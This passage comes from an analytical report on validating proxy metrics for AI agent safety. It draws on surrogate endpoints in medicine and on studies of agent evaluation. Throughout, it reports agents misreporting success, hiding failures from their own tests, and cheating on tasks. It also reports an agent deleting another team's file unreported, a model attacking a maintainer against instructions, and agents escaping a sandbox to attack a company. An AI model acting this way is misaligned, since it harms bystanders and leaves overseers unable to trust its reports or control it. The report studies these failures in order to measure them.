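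AISI's follow-up in October tested whether the model understood what it was doing. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools and added statements to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With more of these statements, the model more often answered, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person. But even with 16 of them, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The model's answers were therefore a poor proxy for its conduct in these tests.

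The agent that deleted the DataTalks.Club database during a migration is an example of a harmful failure. Harmless failures don't lead to incident reports, but they matter for scoring because a system that penalizes them as heavily as harmful ones gives an agent no credit for stopping before it causes harm.

### Prentice's criterion

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem, because a trial that waits for patients to die or have strokes can take years. They often measure something quicker instead, such as blood pressure, which is called a surrogate endpoint. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) gives it as T ⊥ Y | S, meaning that the treatment T is independent of the outcome Y given the surrogate S. If blood pressure is a valid surrogate for stroke, a doctor who knows a patient's blood pressure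 should not predict a stroke any better by also knowing which drug the patient took.

For agents, the treatment is a change of model or policy, the surrogate is the quality score and the outcome is harm:

P(harm | score, version) = P(harm | score)

If 2 percent of the old model's interactions with a score of 0.8 do harm, the score is a valid stand-in for harm in the new model only if 2 percent of the new model's interactions with that score do harm too. Calibration on the old model can't guarantee this, because it uses no data from the new one.

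To test the criterion, an operator could assign jobs to the two versions at random, investigate a sample of interactions with the same score from each, and compare the harm rates. This takes a lot of work when harm is rare. To distinguish a harm rate of 1 percent from 1.5 percent at the usual 5 percent significance and 80 percent power, investigators need about 7,700 interactions from each version. At ten minutes per interaction, that is almost 1,300 hours per version. A smaller study that finds no difference is weak evidence that the criterion holds.

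If an operator uses a score only to choose which of one agent's interactions to review, the score only needs to correlate with harm for that agent. Prentice's criterion matters when the operator uses the score to decide whether one version of the agent is safer than another.

*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) describes a stricter, causal requirement that the treatment affect the outcome only through the surrogate. Few observables in an agent's records could meet it. For example, rerunning a script doesn't leak anyone's address. Reruns and leaks may both be more common when an agent has misunderstood the database, so the number of reruns may predict leaks quite well. But a change that only reduces reruns doesn't correct the misunderstanding.

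### A better score and worse outcomes

Correlation with good outcomes doesn't by itself make a proxy valid, because a change can improve the proxy and still make outcomes worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Suppose a company uses clean runs, meaning runs with no errors or retries, as its proxy for safe migrations. Its old agent writes scripts that stop at records they can't read, while a new version writes scripts that silently skip them. Each version carries out 1,000 migrations.

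| | Clean runs | Harmful clean runs | Other runs | Harmful other runs | All harmful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 600 | 30 (5%) | 400 | 80 (20%) | 110 (11%) |
| New version | 800 | 100 (12.5%) | 200 | 50 (25%) | 150 (15%) |

Clean runs are safer than other runs under both versions, and the new version has more of them. If the company applied the old harm rates to the new version's runs, it would expect 800 × 5% + 200 × 20% = 80 harmful migrations, down from the old version's 110. It gets 150 because the new version has a higher harm rate among both clean runs and other runs. Prentice's criterion fails here because, even when a run is known to be clean, knowing which version produced it improves the prediction of harm.

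*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. For agents, they require that higher scores go with less harm, that the new version's scores are at least as high across the whole range, and that at any given score the new version does no more harm than the old one. The company's forecast applies the old harm rates to the new scores. If the first two conditions hold, this can't raise the expected harm, which here falls from 110 to 80. If the third also holds, actual harm can't exceed the forecast. The example meets the first two conditions but violates the third, which is the only one an operator can't check without harm data from the new version.

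*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* notes that the paradox can occur even when the surrogate and the outcome are perfectly correlated. Suppose the loss per interaction in dollars is 100 minus the score under the old version and 130 minus the score under the new one. If the new version raises the average score by 10 points, the average loss still rises by $20.

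Doctors encountered the paradox in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing those beats with drugs seemed sensible. The researchers first gave patients one of three drugs, which suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of the first 2,309. They then randomly assigned those 1,727 patients to continue with the drug or take a placebo.

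Researchers stopped the trial of two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, early. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, according to Journal Watch (1991), a digest of medical research. That is 8.3 percent against 3.5 percent, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Doctors had hoped the drugs would prevent deaths from irregular heart rhythms, but 43 patients on the drugs died this way, compared with 16 on placebo. The researchers had admitted only patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed, so the proxy had already improved in everyone who went on to take the drugs. Similarly, a company that releases only agent versions that raise its quality score has no guarantee that they do less harm.

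People can also read too much into a proxy's failure. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the CAST result from patients who had survived a heart attack to people with many other heart conditions. Evidence for or against a proxy applies to the population and the kind of change researchers studied. A company that finds clean runs unreliable for judging migrations may still find them a fair guide to how well its agents answer billing questions.

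### Errors that differ between groups

Prentice's criterion also concerns averages, so it can hold even when some people do worse, as *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* shows with an example. Suppose a new agent version stops losing English-speaking customers' records and starts losing as many Spanish-speaking customers' records. If the overall harm rate at each score stays the same, the criterion holds, but the Spanish-speaking customers are worse off.

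A proxy can also be wrong by different amounts for different groups. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. However, less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. Black patients were therefore sicker than White patients with the same score. Among patients whose scores were high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had about 26 percent more chronic conditions than White patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black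 share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The algorithm would have passed a check of its calibration against costs, and only a comparison with actual health revealed the problem. Complaints about agents could mislead operators in a similar way. Suppose an agent harms 10 percent of customers in each of two groups. Half of the harmed customers in the first group complain, but only a tenth in the second do, perhaps because the complaint form is not in their language. The complaint rates are then 5 percent and 1 percent, so the second group appears five times safer. If the operator focuses its reviews where complaints are most common, it will neglect the people least able to report harm.

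### When an imperfect proxy is worth using

Few, if any, observables available to operators will satisfy Prentice's criterion exactly. But waiting for better evidence also has drawbacks, and sometimes that evidence never becomes available, as with most of the coding interactions that Wang and colleagues studied.

Suppose a company's investigators need 90 days to establish how much harm a new agent version does. Half of the company's new versions cause ten more harmful interactions a day than the version they replace, and half cause ten fewer. Over 90 days, a bad version causes 900 extra harmful interactions and a good one prevents 900, so if the company releases every version and waits for the investigators, the effects cancel out on average. Now suppose a proxy available on the first day correctly classifies 75 percent of both good and bad versions, and the company immediately withdraws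 every version the proxy marks as worse. The average release then prevents ½ × 75% × 900 − ½ × 25% × 900 = 225 harmful interactions. A perfect signal on the first day would prevent 450, but one that arrived on day 90 would be too late to prevent any of the harm done by then.

In this example, the proxy is useful if it is right about more than half of the versions. To estimate how often it is right, the company has to look at past changes whose true effect it later learned. It can't estimate this from the correlation between proxy and harm within a single version, as the clean runs showed.

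The answer also depends on how much harm the mistakes cause. If a bad version would cause nine times as much harm as a good one prevents, the proxy has to be right more than 90 percent of the time to do better than holding back every release. With a proxy that is right 75 percent of the time, the average release would cause 675 additional harmful interactions. This is probably the more realistic case for agents that can delete databases or publish private data, and the operator should wait or restrict what the new version can do.

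The company also needs to continue the slow investigations after it has acted on the proxy, so that it can reverse wrong decisions and check whether the proxy is still right as often as it used to be. The proxy may well be right less often once the company starts rewarding agents for a good score.

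## Task progress and reported completion

Progress has the largest weight in SWARM's formula. An operator of real agents can score it by accepting the agent's own report, counting the subgoals it reached, running tests on its output or inspecting the state of the environment when it stops. These methods can give different results for the same run.

| Measure | In the database migration | What it can miss |
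|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | "The migration is complete" | Work the agent did badly or not at all |
| Subgoals reached | Script written, run finished, old server off | A later step that spoils the earlier ones |
| Tests passed | Row counts match | Anything nobody wrote a test for |
| Final state | One column missing, if someone compares the tables in full | Rules broken on the way, and effects elsewhere |

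Subgoals are useful on long tasks, where a pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish an agent that did most of the work from one that did none. But partial progress doesn't always help the user. A bank transfer, for example, has two subgoals, taking money out of one account and adding it to another. An agent that stops after the first has made 50 percent progress but left the customer worse off than if it had never started.

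The final state is the best of these measures when the task's result is stored in a database, though checks on it also make mistakes. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) reviewed customer-service runs by hand in *Beyond Task Completion* and found tasks whose definitions left out legitimate solutions, so the database comparison penalised agents that chose one. In other runs, the simulated customer ended the conversation while confirming an action, the agent never carried it out, and the run passed by accident. A checker may also be unable to see the final state. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists phone tasks that judge models wrongly marked as failed because the change, such as a deleted database item, did not show on the screen.

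### Agents that wrongly report success

An airline's agent tells a customer that it has updated the reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of it. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this a false success. To measure how common it is, Advani examined 9,876 runs on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, by agents from eight model families. Of these runs, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by matching phrases in the agent's closing message, and human labels agreed in 91.5 percent of a sample of 200.

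The last column below is calculated from Advani's counts. It assumes that every successful run ended with a claim of success, so the true figures may be lower.

| Domain | Runs that succeeded | False successes, as a share of failures | Success rate when the agent claims success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 78% | 45% | At most 89% |
| Retail | 78% | 47% | At most 88% |
| Telecom | 89% | 3% | At most 99.6% |

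The agent's claim of success is therefore some evidence that it succeeded, but about one such claim in nine is false in the airline and retail domains. In telecom, the simulated customer can also operate the system and see whether the repair worked. That may be why false successes are so rare there, although Advani notes that one domain with 15 cases is too little evidence to be sure.

The rate of false success also varies by model, from 13 percent of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but in these runs it used that reasoning to explain why the action should have worked and did not check whether it had.

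Advani found the same problem in AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents operate simulated personal apps and record "success" or "fail" when they finish. The agents recorded "success" in 76 percent of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status. Advani left out two of the four agent designs because they recorded "success" whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome.

Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated may not get an honest answer. When AISI tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

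### Why judge models miss false successes

A common remedy is to have a second model read the trajectory and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tried five judge models with five prompts each. The best of the 25 combinations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed, had an AUC of only 0.64 at telling false successes from real ones. Giving that judge the full task specification, which the agent had not seen, produced an AUC of 0.63.

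The judges seem to have taken confident language as evidence of completion. Advani also measured how they ranked false successes against honest failures, in which the agent admits it could not do the job. Both kinds of run failed, so a judge that recognised this would score about 0.5. The judges scored 0.18 to 0.30, which means they usually considered the honest agent the bigger failure, and an operator who scored agents with them would penalise honesty.

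All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. On phone tasks, where the screen often shows the result, judges reach roughly 86 to 92 percent accuracy.

Advani got better results with a much simpler method, a classifier trained on the words and word pairs in trajectories, which reached an AUC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Advani also reports that when each method flags a tenth of all runs, the classifier catches 72 percent of false successes and the best judge only 13 percent. That comparison is unfair to the judge, because the published recall and precision imply that false successes made up about 45 percent of its test runs and only about 7 percent of the classifier's. Even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of its runs would catch little more than a fifth of the false successes. The classifier still has the higher AUC, which doesn't depend on the base rate.

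The AppWorld comparison has a more serious flaw. Advani reports a best AUC of 0.54 for the judges and 0.95 for a classifier. But the judges saw only failed runs, half of which had reported success, so a perfect judge would have marked them all as failed and had an AUC of 0.5. The classifier was predicting which failed agents had reported success, which an operator can read in the status field.

Even on τ²-bench, the classifier needs labelled data from the domain where it is used. It scored 0.67 to 0.70 when trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, and a simple version needed 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind to get back to about 0.8. Rewriting honest failures in a confident style also changed the verdict in 20 to 25 percent of cases, for both classifiers and judges.

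### Why omissions are harder to detect than loops

A program can detect an agent stuck in a loop by counting repeated calls, but an omission leaves no such repeats to count. Naagarajan and Streif use "omission" for a silent failure in which the agent stops while the goal is still within reach. In one of their airline runs, which had four steps and no errors, the agent looked up the customer's details and politely transferred the customer to a human without making the change the task required.

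To find out how common omissions were, they replayed 596 failed runs and looked for a step after which the goal could no longer be reached. Only 66 runs (11 percent) had one, and the rest were omissions. They then tried a loop detector that looks for repeated calls and tool sequences. It found repetition in 27 percent of failed runs, but also in 14 percent of successful ones, for an AUC of 0.57.

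Recognising an omission, unlike recognising a loop, requires knowing what the agent should have done. Some tasks require no change to the database, so a transfer to a human can be the right outcome for one customer and a failure for another.

Naagarajan and Streif could detect failures with an AUC of 0.79 from the internal numbers a model computes just before each action. The AUC fell to 0.62 on 73 failures without any tool error. Many operators can't use this method because they rent their models from companies that don't expose these internal numbers.

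The agents in this study were weak, succeeding in only 64 of 660 runs, and better agents may fail differently. In τ²-bench runs by GPT-4.1, 63 percent of retail failures and 87 percent of telecom failures included a step that made the goal impossible to achieve. This matters for harm because a colleague can usually still do the job after an omission, but a customer may lose their seat if an agent cancels the wrong booking.

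### Predicting failure from the first tool call

Some failures are predictable early in the run. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) had agents answer questions by searching a Wikipedia-like environment. Some runs received faithful pages, while in others the researchers deliberately substituted unrelated paragraphs or plausible pages that did not contain the answer. They then trained a simple statistical model to predict failure from the first search alone. Its inputs included text lengths, words that express uncertainty, and how many words the question shared with the query and the returned page.

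| Agent | AUC, all runs | AUC without the unrelated paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.76 |

This is impressive for one step, but the experiment made prediction easier than it would be in practice. Bad pages almost guaranteed a bad answer. On a scale where 100 means the answer's words match the correct answer exactly, Qwen averaged 44.8 with faithful pages, 22.3 with no pages and 4.7 with unrelated paragraphs. Much of the prediction task was therefore detecting that a page did not fit the question. In another condition, faithful results followed a misleading early one, and Qwen's average recovered to 39.1. The prediction tests excluded those runs, and a predictor that uses only the first result would probably have raised many false alarms on them.

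An early warning is valuable because the operator can stop the agent before it does anything irreversible, but the operator also needs a better option. Ignoring the bad pages and answering from memory would help GPT-4o, which averages 52.7 without any pages, but would barely help Llama, which averages 2.9. An early warning also would not have prevented the database migration from failing, because the first step, inspecting the old tables, went well.

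### Passing tests and acceptable work

Tests check the output itself, so an agent's confident closing message can't affect their results. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated whether code that passes its tests is good enough to use. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. Most of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, without being told whether a human or an agent had written each patch.

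The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to adjust for their strictness. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were still on average 24 percentage points below test pass rates, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. METR also converted both rates into the length of task a model can complete half of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was a task that takes a person about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers, though METR regards these estimates as less stable.

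Some of the rejected patches had poor style, others did not fix the fault, and others broke unrelated code. Only the last group makes things worse for people who already use the software, so these results don't show that half of the patches were harmful. METR also points out that the agents had one attempt and could not respond to a review, and that the newest model in the study was Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

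Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that tests taken from a real pull request can reject valid solutions because they were written to check one particular change. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where maintainers found a valid patch among the rejected ones for one of 27 issues.

An agent can also pass a test by finding the answer instead of working it out. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this solution contamination, meaning that the agent uses information it would not have had in the real situation the test imitates. The patch may be flawless, but the pass is weak evidence of how well the agent will handle a fault that nobody has fixed yet.

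### Completing a task by cheating

Looking up the answer is a mild form of reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Agents also break rules while reaching a correct result, which Cao and colleagues call corrupt success. Advani cites their finding that agents violated procedure in 27 to 78 percent of the successes reported on a customer-service benchmark, for example by skipping a required policy check.

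The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs. The highest rates were 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Small differences between models mean little, since the 4.1 percent rate for Claude Opus 5.5 has a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

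In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a build cache that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A check on free disk space would have recorded complete success.

Operators can use these rates to compare models on the same scenarios, but not to predict how much cheating to expect elsewhere. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a METR report in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts at an early version of one set of tasks. An operator whose tasks offer fewer shortcuts would presumably see far less cheating.

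Cheating is easiest to detect afterwards when it is blatant and the record is short. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that a judge model was highly effective in clear cases on programming problems, where agents could write the expected answers into the code or edit the tests. Long runs are harder to check. A Chinese news report, *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (Yang, 2026), describes a collection of research-agent runs averaging 264 commands, typically only one of which was the cheat.

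Cheating can also affect people with no connection to the task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

### How much weight progress deserves

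Aiersilan and Savitt favour progress because it is the only one of their five observables that is directly measured. That is a fair reason within their set, since the others record how the work went or how the counterparty reacted. In deployment, whether the reason holds depends on how the operator measures progress.

The table shows the scores of two example airline runs under SWARM's default weights and under the set that puts 0.8 on progress. Both runs fail, with no rework, rejections or flags. In one, the agent falsely claims success and the customer is pleased (engagement 0.2). In the other, the agent admits that it could not help (engagement −0.2).

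| Run | Progress | p, weight 0.4 | p, weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success, going by the agent's report | 1 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| False success, going by the database | 0 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Honest failure | 0 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

A heavier weight on progress almost doubles the reward for a false claim, from 0.17 to 0.32, if the operator believes the agent. If the operator checks the database instead, the heavier weight rightly lowers the scores of both failures and makes them almost equal. A heavy weight therefore makes sense when the operator measures the final state accurately and wants to know whether users got what they asked for.

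Weighting progress more heavily makes less sense for harm to anyone else. The agent that deleted the other team's file made as much progress as one that freed the same space harmlessly, so progress adds the same amount to both scores. A heavier weight on progress also leaves less weight for the misuse flags. For a run that is perfect except for an engagement of 0.2, one flag lowers the score from 0.84 to 0.81 under the default weights, but only from 0.863 to 0.857 when progress has a weight of 0.8.

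Operators can learn more from the final state by also checking the parts that the agent had no reason to touch. This check would have exposed the deleted file. However, it requires a list of permitted changes, and the database comparisons that Cao and colleagues reviewed show that such a list can easily omit legitimate ones. The check also covers only systems that the operator can read, so it would miss the advertiser's copy of the 300 addresses.

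## Rework, retries and reverted changes

Checking the final state doesn't show how many attempts the agent needed. Operators can count those attempts, and the usual assumption is that more rework means a worse interaction. The database migration had one rework, when the agent corrected its script after the date error. That correction was competent and unrelated to the missing privacy markers. If the engineer had spotted the missing column and asked for a new script, the count would have risen to two, but 300 people would have kept their addresses private.

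A raw count adds together events that mean different things.

| Kind of rework | In the migration | Sign of trouble? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fixes its own error | It corrects the date format and reruns the script | Usually not, if the fix works |
| The agent repeats a failed call | It runs the same script four times unchanged | Yes, it is stuck |
| The user corrects the agent | "You left out the privacy column" | Yes, but someone has caught the error |
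| The user changes the request | "Please move the order history too" | No |
| Someone reverts the work later | A colleague restores the old server a week later | Usually, though plans also change |

Corrections and changed requests are hard to tell apart, because developers often work out what they want by looking at what the agent has produced. Both are very common. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 real coding sessions in *SWE-chat* and found that users pushed back after about 46 percent of prompts. Yet a judge model gave 87.5 percent of the sessions a success rating of at least 50 out of 100. Pushback is too frequent to single out the rare harmful interaction.

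Most corrections also concern minor damage. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did. In 38 percent the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 27 percent it had misread what the developer wanted. In 90.5 percent of episodes, the developer lost effort and trust but suffered no irreversible damage. That share is approximate, because the judge model that rated severity agreed with human experts on only 64 percent of a sample. The data also omit developers who rejected the output without comment or repaired the code by hand.

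### Repeating a failure and recovering from one

Whether a retry is a bad sign depends on what the agent changes before trying again. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in several harnesses on the same tasks. They then read ten pairs of runs, each with the same model and task but different harnesses, and classified how the agent responded to each of 192 failure signals, such as an error message or a failed test. In runs that passed, 81 percent of responses were diagnosis or repair, compared with 56 percent in runs that failed. The agent simply repeated itself in 1 percent of responses in passing runs and 11 percent in failing runs.

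The difference in repetition is based on only 11 events, seven of them in a single run. Stronger evidence comes from OpenHands, a harness that stops a run after several identical failing actions. It stopped 55 runs this way, and only one scored above zero. In 48 of the 55, the model Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. However, a stopped run cannot recover, and on one of these tasks Kimi succeeded with the same design in two other harnesses. A poor fit between the model and the editing tool partly caused the loop.

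Counting failed calls can rank a successful run below an unsuccessful one. In one pair of runs, Kimi had to move a text box in an image under two different harnesses. In the first, two attempts crashed and a third hung until the harness cut it off after five minutes. Kimi worked out that its script never told the image editor to quit, checked the output and passed. The second harness had no time limit on commands, so Kimi's first call to the image editor hung until the task's 40-minute deadline. The successful run had three failed calls on record, and the unsuccessful run had none. If each failed call counted as a rework, SWARM's formula would take 0.39 off the successful run's raw score and nothing off the other's.

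An apparent repair can also be false. Another task required a simulated games console to match a reference image exactly, and Kimi had to devise its own test. After some real repairs, it made the remaining mismatch disappear from its test by comparing two different frames of video, then reported a perfect match. The benchmark's grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. In a different harness, the same model fixed the underlying fault and passed. Both trajectories show a mismatch shrinking to zero through repeated work, so an operator would have to check what the agent compared to tell the false repair from the real one.

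Errors may also make later steps less successful, because the failed call and its error message stay in the text the model reads before each new action. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on simulated household tasks. The model completed 40.1 percent of tasks when its history contained no errors, and 6.7 percent when errors filled at least 40 percent of it. Hard tasks cause both more errors and more failures, so the researchers also paused runs partway, inserted one to three failed actions that changed nothing in the simulation, and let the model continue. This lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points. The same amount of neutral text also lowered it, and the errors lowered it by only 1.9 to 3.8 points more.

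The direct effect is therefore real but much smaller than the 33-point gap, and the experiment tested only one small model in one environment. An error message that explains the problem, like the timeout in the image task, may well help more than it hurts.

Some patterns of repetition are more informative than a total count. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules to count patterns in 2,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified by five combinations of model and harness.

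| Pattern | Solved runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Search loop: at least ten searches or file reads in a row, with no edit or test | 41.1% | 56.1% |
| Rereading: the same file three times within ten actions, with no edit to it | 34.0% | 44.7% |
| Repeated query: the same search twice within ten actions | 9.6% | 11.4% |
| Oscillation: at least two cycles of reading, editing and rereading a file, where the edit fails or is undone | 5.0% | 8.8% |

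Search loops, rereading, repeated queries and oscillation are all more common in failed runs, but none of them reliably distinguishes failed runs from successful ones. Using search loops to flag failure gives an AUC of about 0.58. Of the runs that contained a search loop, 34 percent failed, compared with 27 percent of all runs. Part of this difference reflects task difficulty, since search loops occurred in 34 percent of runs on easy tasks and 68 percent on hard ones. On a second benchmark, search loops were still more common in failed runs, but the link between rereading and failure was weaker, and repeated queries and oscillation were more common in solved runs.

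A rework count would miss the most dependable of the four patterns, because that pattern involves no failed calls or redone work. The share of failed actions is also an unreliable way to rank agents. Codex with GPT-5.4 solved more tasks than OpenCode with Claude Opus 4.6 (78.4 percent versus 71.4 percent), even though a larger share of its actions failed in a typical run (8.0 percent versus 4.4 percent).

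### Code survival and merging

Users react within minutes, but a reversion may come weeks later. To capture part of this, Wang and colleagues measure code survival, the share of an interaction's code that remains in the final merged change. An agent saves its work in commits, each a recorded set of edits, and the formula adds up all the commits c that came from one interaction:

survival = Σ lines_in_final(c) / Σ lines_total(c)

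Here lines_total counts the lines the commit added or modified, and lines_in_final counts those that are in the merged change. If an interaction produced two commits of 80 and 20 lines, and 60 lines of the first and 15 of the second remain, its survival is 75/100 = 0.75. The calculation matches lines by file and text, so a line that a colleague moves to another file before the merge counts as lost. An interaction with no traceable commit gets no value.

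This measure doesn't cover what happens to code after it is merged, and findings about how long merged code lasts depend heavily on the method. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 854,139 merged lines through 88 analyses, 22 of them on Devin, an agent that works largely on its own. When they counted every line as independent evidence, 15 of the 22 found that developers modified Devin's code sooner than human code. But lines in the same project often change together, and when the researchers allowed for that, only three of the 22 still found a difference, no more than they found with randomly shuffled labels. Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code.

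A later edit may fix a bug or just extend code that works. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an earlier study by Rahman and Shihab in which developers changed agent code less often than human code, but more often to correct it. The newer paper shows that such findings can depend on how edits are classified. Its keyword-based labels agreed poorly with human labels, and only the keyword method suggested that developers modify Devin's code for different reasons than human code.

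Merging is easier to record than code survival but just as ambiguous. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues inspected 353 rejected pull requests from coding agents in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026). Only 35.7 percent were clear failures by the agent. Another 31.2 percent were rejected for reasons such as duplicated or superseded work, and the remaining 33.1 percent had no visible reason. Of 364 merged pull requests, 15.4 percent had needed feedback or commits from a reviewer.

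These differences can change which agent looks better. In their larger dataset, projects rejected 46 percent of Devin's pull requests and 29 percent of OpenAI Codex's. But the agent was clearly at fault in 24 percent of the Devin rejections they inspected and 48 percent of the Codex ones. Applying those shares to all pull requests gives a clear failure rate of about 11 percent for Devin and 14 percent for Codex. If every unexplained rejection was also the agent's fault, the rates would be about 25 and 24 percent. The gap in rejection rates is therefore weak evidence of which agent does worse work.

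### Predicting real outcomes from behaviour

Wang and colleagues used code merging and survival to find out which behaviours matter in practice. Their interactions came from real use of OpenHands, each running from a user's message to the point where the agent declared that it had finished. A model looked for 24 signals, of which 13 describe mistakes by the agent, nine describe the user's next message and two describe faults in the surrounding infrastructure. The model was not shown whether anyone had merged the code.

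The table shows the difference in success rates with and without each signal, in percentage points. It covers the few interactions with a known outcome and two benchmarks, where success means passing the tests.

| Signal | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete implementation | −21 | −21 | +1 |
| Insufficient testing | −21 | −14 | −1 |
| Insufficient debugging | −18 | −15 | +2 |
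| Insufficient analysis of existing code | −15 | −15 | −4 |
| Same failed action three or more times | −20 | −19 | +6 |
| Risky action without permission | +19 (16 cases) | 0 | +5 |
| User corrects the agent | n/a | n/a | −3 |
| User changes direction | n/a | n/a | −1 |
| User asks to remove or revert work | n/a | n/a | −13 |

Each of the core failures in the first four rows was associated with a success rate roughly 15 to 21 points lower on the benchmarks, but three of the four made almost no difference in real use. This is likely because a benchmark run is a single attempt, whereas a real user can reply "you forgot the error handling" and merge the result of the next interaction. The unfinished first interaction is then also labeled "merged".

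Requests to revert work had the largest clear effect in real use, at −13 points. The researchers discuss this as an effect on code survival, and to that extent part of it is expected, because code that users ask the agent to remove is unlikely to survive. Corrections and changes of direction had effects too small to distinguish reliably from zero. An operator who counted all three as rework would dilute the one informative signal with two that are much more common.

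The positive figures for loops and risky actions are harder to explain. Loops may be more common in long sessions on work that the user was determined to finish, and a loop that ended with nothing committed would usually have no outcome label. Risky actions include pushing code straight to the main branch, which helps it get into the product. Whatever the cause, a score fitted to these outcomes would probably not penalise an agent for taking risks without permission, and might slightly reward it.

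The researchers then trained small models, which they call critics, to predict the outcome from the trajectory. The AUCs below come from interactions held out of the training data.

| Critic's training | AUC for merging | AUC for survival |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| With real outcomes | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| With real outcomes and the 24 signals | 0.58 | 0.69 |

Critics that had learned only from benchmarks did slightly worse than guessing, so a score developed on test results can fail on real outcomes.

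The benefit of the 24 signals is less certain. They raised the AUC for survival from 0.65 to 0.69 but lowered it for merging from 0.64 to 0.58. The 0.69 also comes from the best of three versions, which counted an interaction as successful only if all its code survived. A version that required half the code to survive scored 0.54, and one that predicted the exact share scored 0.51. With 1,083 test interactions, sampling error is about 0.03 either way, so a gain of 0.04 is weak evidence.

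Wang and colleagues prefer survival to merging as an outcome, partly because critics predict it with a higher AUC. They also argue that survival can be traced to a single interaction, which is a good reason, but the AUCs add little support. Without the 24 signals, critics predict the two outcomes about equally well. An outcome can also be easy to predict without being a good measure of whether the work helped anyone. The database migration would count as a success on both outcomes, since the company merged the script and kept every line.

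The signals were more clearly useful for choosing among attempts. On 148 benchmark tasks where some of the eight attempts succeeded and others failed, the best survival critic picked a successful attempt 73.8 percent of the time, compared with 57.9 percent for a random choice. Over all 500 tasks, the gain was just under five points. Adding the signals to the merge critic raised its rate of picking a successful attempt from 57.1 to 72.1 percent, even though its AUC for real merges fell. A critic that is good at picking code that passes tests can therefore still be poor at predicting what a project will accept.

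### When zero rework means that nobody looked

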